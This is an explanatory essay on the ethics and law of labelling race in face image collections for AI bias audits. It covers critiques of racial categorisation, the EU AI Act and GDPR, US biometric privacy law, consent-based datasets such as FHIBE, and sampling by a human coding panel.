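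*Facecraft*, an article about psychology experiments that use photographs of faces, argues that researchers who map racial categories onto faces make race look like a fact about the body. It calls this a form of "racecraft", a term from the sociologist Karen Fields and the historian Barbara Fields for reasoning that takes race as given and hides how racism produces it. For example, people say that a guard followed a customer around a shop "because she was Black", as if her skin had caused the guard's behavior.

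When a developer tests a race classifier only on faces whose race the coders agreed on and reports 90% accuracy, readers may conclude that the racial categories are inherent in the faces.

Hanna and colleagues object that research on fair algorithms treats race as a fixed attribute of individuals rather than as a product of institutions and history. If an archive is full of Black men's mugshots, that is because police chose to release those pictures and newspapers chose to print them, and a count of Black faces does not capture those choices.

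Inferring race from faces also raises a problem of consent. Someone who posts wedding photographs has not agreed to let software record the guests' race, and the guests may not know the pictures are online. Auditors cannot ask everyone who appears in a collection of 400 million images.

Others can also misuse what auditors release. A file that links race labels to image addresses would let anyone look up pictures of Middle Eastern men, along with the web pages they came from. A landlord could use a released classifier to screen applicants by race from their profile pictures, or the police could use it to sort footage of a protest by race.

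An audit may serve a bad purpose even if nobody misuses it. If an audit shows that a police face recognition system was trained on too few Black faces, the vendor can add more, and the police can then track Black people more reliably. Hanna and colleagues cite J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who argues that studying whether algorithms are fair sidesteps larger questions, such as whether to put people in cages at all.

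### The case for labelling

The best-known dispute about a biased algorithm began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica compared the scores of Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. Hanna and colleagues point out that the journalists did not know how the county had determined each defendant's race. Although the race labels were poorly documented, ProPublica could not have compared the two groups without them.

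Girrbach and colleagues found that Black and Middle Eastern people appear disproportionately with words about crime, which they could not have found without labelling race. A model can learn that association from the images whether or not anyone has labelled them, so refusing to label race spares people a label without removing the association.

Developers may also use ethical doubts as a reason not to look. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes an "ethics nihilism" in which developers skip bias checks because they have no responsible way to do them. (Sony is promoting its own dataset as the remedy, so it has an interest in this diagnosis.)

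The purpose of a label also matters. Mucher and colleagues argue that American law distinguishes classifying people to investigate discrimination from classifying them to assign benefits or burdens. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, but courts accept testing for discrimination, such as having a Black tester and a White tester ask about the same flat. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.

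This is a good argument for the audit itself, but it does not cover what other people do with the labels afterwards. It is also less clear-cut when a developer uses the labels to rebalance training data, because race then affects whose pictures a model learns from, even though nobody loses a university place.

The objection in *Facecraft* is harder to answer, because good intentions don't make a category less misleading. One response is to replace the usual categories, as Benthall and Haynes propose, with "race-like" groups that an algorithm finds from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reject this proposal because race has real effects even though people invented it, and because groups based on where people live may mean little in a courtroom or a school. They also expect people to read the new groups as races. An auditor who sorted faces into numbered clusters would have the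 same trouble, since readers would soon name the clusters.

### What each side could accept

Hanna and colleagues accept that researchers need to measure race to detect unequal performance and unequal harm. They want researchers to consider who is classifying whom and for what purpose, and to take account of the people most affected.

Girrbach and colleagues require anyone who requests their race labels or classifier to acknowledge the ethical problems. This will stop some careless uses, but an applicant can sign dishonestly, and anyone can run FairFace on the same public images instead.

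Publishing only totals protects people better than publishing individual labels. Nobody can find a particular person from the statement that 15% of the labelled boxes show Black people, and the auditors can delete the individual labels afterwards. But then nobody else can check the labels, for example to find out whether desert camouflage leads the LAION-400M classifier to label soldiers Middle Eastern. A reasonable compromise is to publish totals and let outside checkers see the individual labels under a contract that forbids other uses.

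Keeping the labels secret does not address the objection of critics who think the labelling itself does the harm. Reporting how coders' votes were split might partly address it. Writing "four in ten viewers saw this man as Latino" instead of "Latino: 0.4" makes clear that the figure describes viewers' perceptions and is not a measurement of the man.

### The law in the European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that categorise individuals by biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets".

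This exception seems to fit audits. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding on courts, explain that developers may need such labels to make sure a dataset does not over-represent one group.

Where the exception doesn't apply, reporting only totals does not avoid the ban. The guidelines list software that counts demographics, including ethnicity, as an example of individual categorisation, presumably because it has to classify each person before it can count them. The Future of Privacy Forum says such counting falls outside the ban, which contradicts the guidelines. An auditor who labels an archive of lawfully acquired photographs can therefore rely on the exception, but a shop that uses a camera to count its customers by race probably cannot.

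It is unclear whether scraped collections count as "lawfully acquired". The AI Act separately bans untargeted scraping of faces for facial recognition databases. According to the guidelines, that ban does not apply to face collections for training or testing AI in which nobody is identified. The scraping may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

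Some audits fall outside the ban. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover systems that sort people by skin colour, so an auditor may measure skin tone. The ban concerns natural persons, so it should not apply to wholly generated faces. The Act also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, although an academic who uses a commercial model may not qualify.

The GDPR has its own rule, which forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. The AI Act originally gave the providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, a limited permission to use such data against bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that develop or use other AI systems and models. The developer of an image generator can now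 rely on it if the processing is strictly necessary and meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
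- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The fourth condition appears to rule out showing individual labels to outside checkers, so the public would have to trust the company's own audit. University researchers who neither develop nor use the audited model don't seem to be covered, and would need another exception in the GDPR, such as the one for research. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits searching for bias but does not require it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators in July 2026.

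### The law in the United States

The strictest American rules come from the states. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to obtain a person's written release before collecting a scan of "face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional, though a 2024 amendment stops them from claiming separately for each repeated scan. The act excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over measurements that companies took from photographs.

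Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has no exception for research on bias. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photographs with measurements of the faces, in the hope of making face recognition fairer. Illinois residents sued IBM, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the set. Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022, but only because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

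In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone. Under that ruling, the act probably does not cover a classifier's seven race scores. It may cover the numerical description of a face that the network computes to produce those scores, so auditors have good reason not to store it. Illinois state courts do not have to follow the ruling.

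Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. In 2025 the legislature exempted the development and evaluation of AI models from it, unless the system is used to identify specific individuals.

Public bodies also face constitutional limits. Mucher and colleagues warn that if a government required AI companies to meet racial targets, this could count as compelled speech. An American school district would probably take less legal risk by commissioning an audit of an image generator than by demanding that a fixed share of the lawyers in its images be Black.

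### Captions and the origin of images

An auditor can search captions for words such as "Black" or "Mexican" without analysing faces. This shows how the collection's text describes each group, which matters because models learn from those words. It does not measure racial composition, because most captions do not mention race and people probably mention it more often when they find it remarkable.

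Suppose a collection has 900 pictures of White doctors and 100 of Black doctors. If captions mention race for 1% of the White doctors and 20% of the Black doctors, a caption search will find 9 White doctors and 20 Black doctors. Girrbach and colleagues also considered captions too uninformative to use alone.

An image's origin, such as the country of the website or the place where the picture was taken, measures geographic coverage, which may be what an auditor wants to know. If hardly any pictures come from Nigeria, a model trained on the collection will probably be bad at Nigerian kitchens and weddings as well as Nigerian faces. Race labels would not reveal this gap, because everyone labeled Black could be American.

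But an image's origin cannot substitute for the race of the people in it. Assuming that pictures from British websites show Britain's racial mix repeats the mistake of using BISG in Ferguson, where the candidates' racial mix differed from the residents'. British newspapers may show few of the country's Black residents, and some of the Black people they show may live abroad, in Lagos for example.

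Mucher and colleagues' use of places, surnames and occupations does not avoid labelling either, since they still needed Gemini to label each generated face.

### Image sets made with consent

Another approach is to pay volunteers for pictures of themselves and ask them how they identify. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's use of this approach to build the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Participants received information about the project and its risks before they consented (Scimex, *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*). Meta's Casual Conversations and its successor also contain recordings of paid volunteers.

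| | FHIBE (2025) | Casual Conversations (2021) | Casual Conversations v2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Almost 2,000 | 3,011 | 5,567 |
| Material | Over 10,000 photographs | About 45,000 videos | About 26,000 videos |
| Origin | 81 countries or regions | United States | Seven countries |
| Race or ancestry | Self-reported ancestry | None | None |

Meta's two datasets include participants' self-reported age and gender and annotators' ratings of their skin tone, but not their race. Auditors can therefore use the datasets to test a gender classifier or to check whether a model works worse on dark skin, but not to test a race classifier.

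FHIBE comes closer, because participants chose the world regions of their ancestry, such as Africa or Asia, with the option to add sub-regions and to choose more than one. But ancestry is not the same as self-identified race. A Black American might choose Africa, the Americas or both. "Middle Eastern" is not an option, so a tester would have to construct it from Western Asia and parts of Northern Africa. A Peruvian with four Japanese grandparents might well choose Eastern Asia, and the tester would then have to decide whether to count the label "Latino" as a mistake.

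The set is also small for this purpose. If 100 participants report South American ancestry and a classifier labels half of them Latino, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The set has about five pictures of each person, but these reduce the error less than pictures of different people would, because classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes on the same face. Expanding the set would be costly, since Nature Asia reports that its makers found it challenging and expensive to produce.

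Even so, the participants' own answers can reveal mistakes that coders and a classifier share, for example about people with North African ancestry. Developers can also use FHIBE to test a finished model directly, such as by checking whether it detects faces less reliably for people with African ancestry. A developer who cares only about such performance gaps may not need to label anyone in the training data.

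FHIBE cannot show who is in a scraped collection. A classifier that recognises 65% of the Latinos in FHIBE will get that score whether the scraped collection is 5% or 20% Latino, because the test doesn't use the collection. An auditor could use FHIBE's error rates to correct a count of the collection, but would first have to run a race classifier on the collection to get that count. The error rates may also be different for scraped images, because FHIBE's participants knew what the pictures were for, while web collections are full of crowds, blurred faces and odd crops.

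### A diverse panel and a random sample

The most practical replacement for labelling everyone is to have people label a random sample. A sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In the LAION-400M audit, that would mean labelling roughly one person for every 200,000 boxes. This method also leaves no classifier for others to misuse.

The panel of coders should be as diverse as the viewers the audit is about. If seven people each spend ten seconds on every face, the whole task takes about 19 hours of work. The coders still guess the race of people who never agreed to it. But publishing the split votes makes it obvious that race is a judgement, which partly answers *Facecraft*.

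Hand coding becomes impractical when an audit makes many comparisons. Girrbach and colleagues studied gender for more than 2,000 words. Coding race by hand for that many words, with only 100 pictured people per word, would take the panel almost 3,900 hours. An auditor could then justify using a classifier, with a hand-coded sample to correct its errors and tight control over the individual labels. To measure the overall composition, or to make one comparison such as crime captions against the rest, an auditor has little reason to run a race classifier on everyone.

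Hand coding also has a legal advantage in Europe. Article 5 of the EU AI Act restricts AI systems, so it does not apply to people who label pictures by hand, although the GDPR still applies to their notes.
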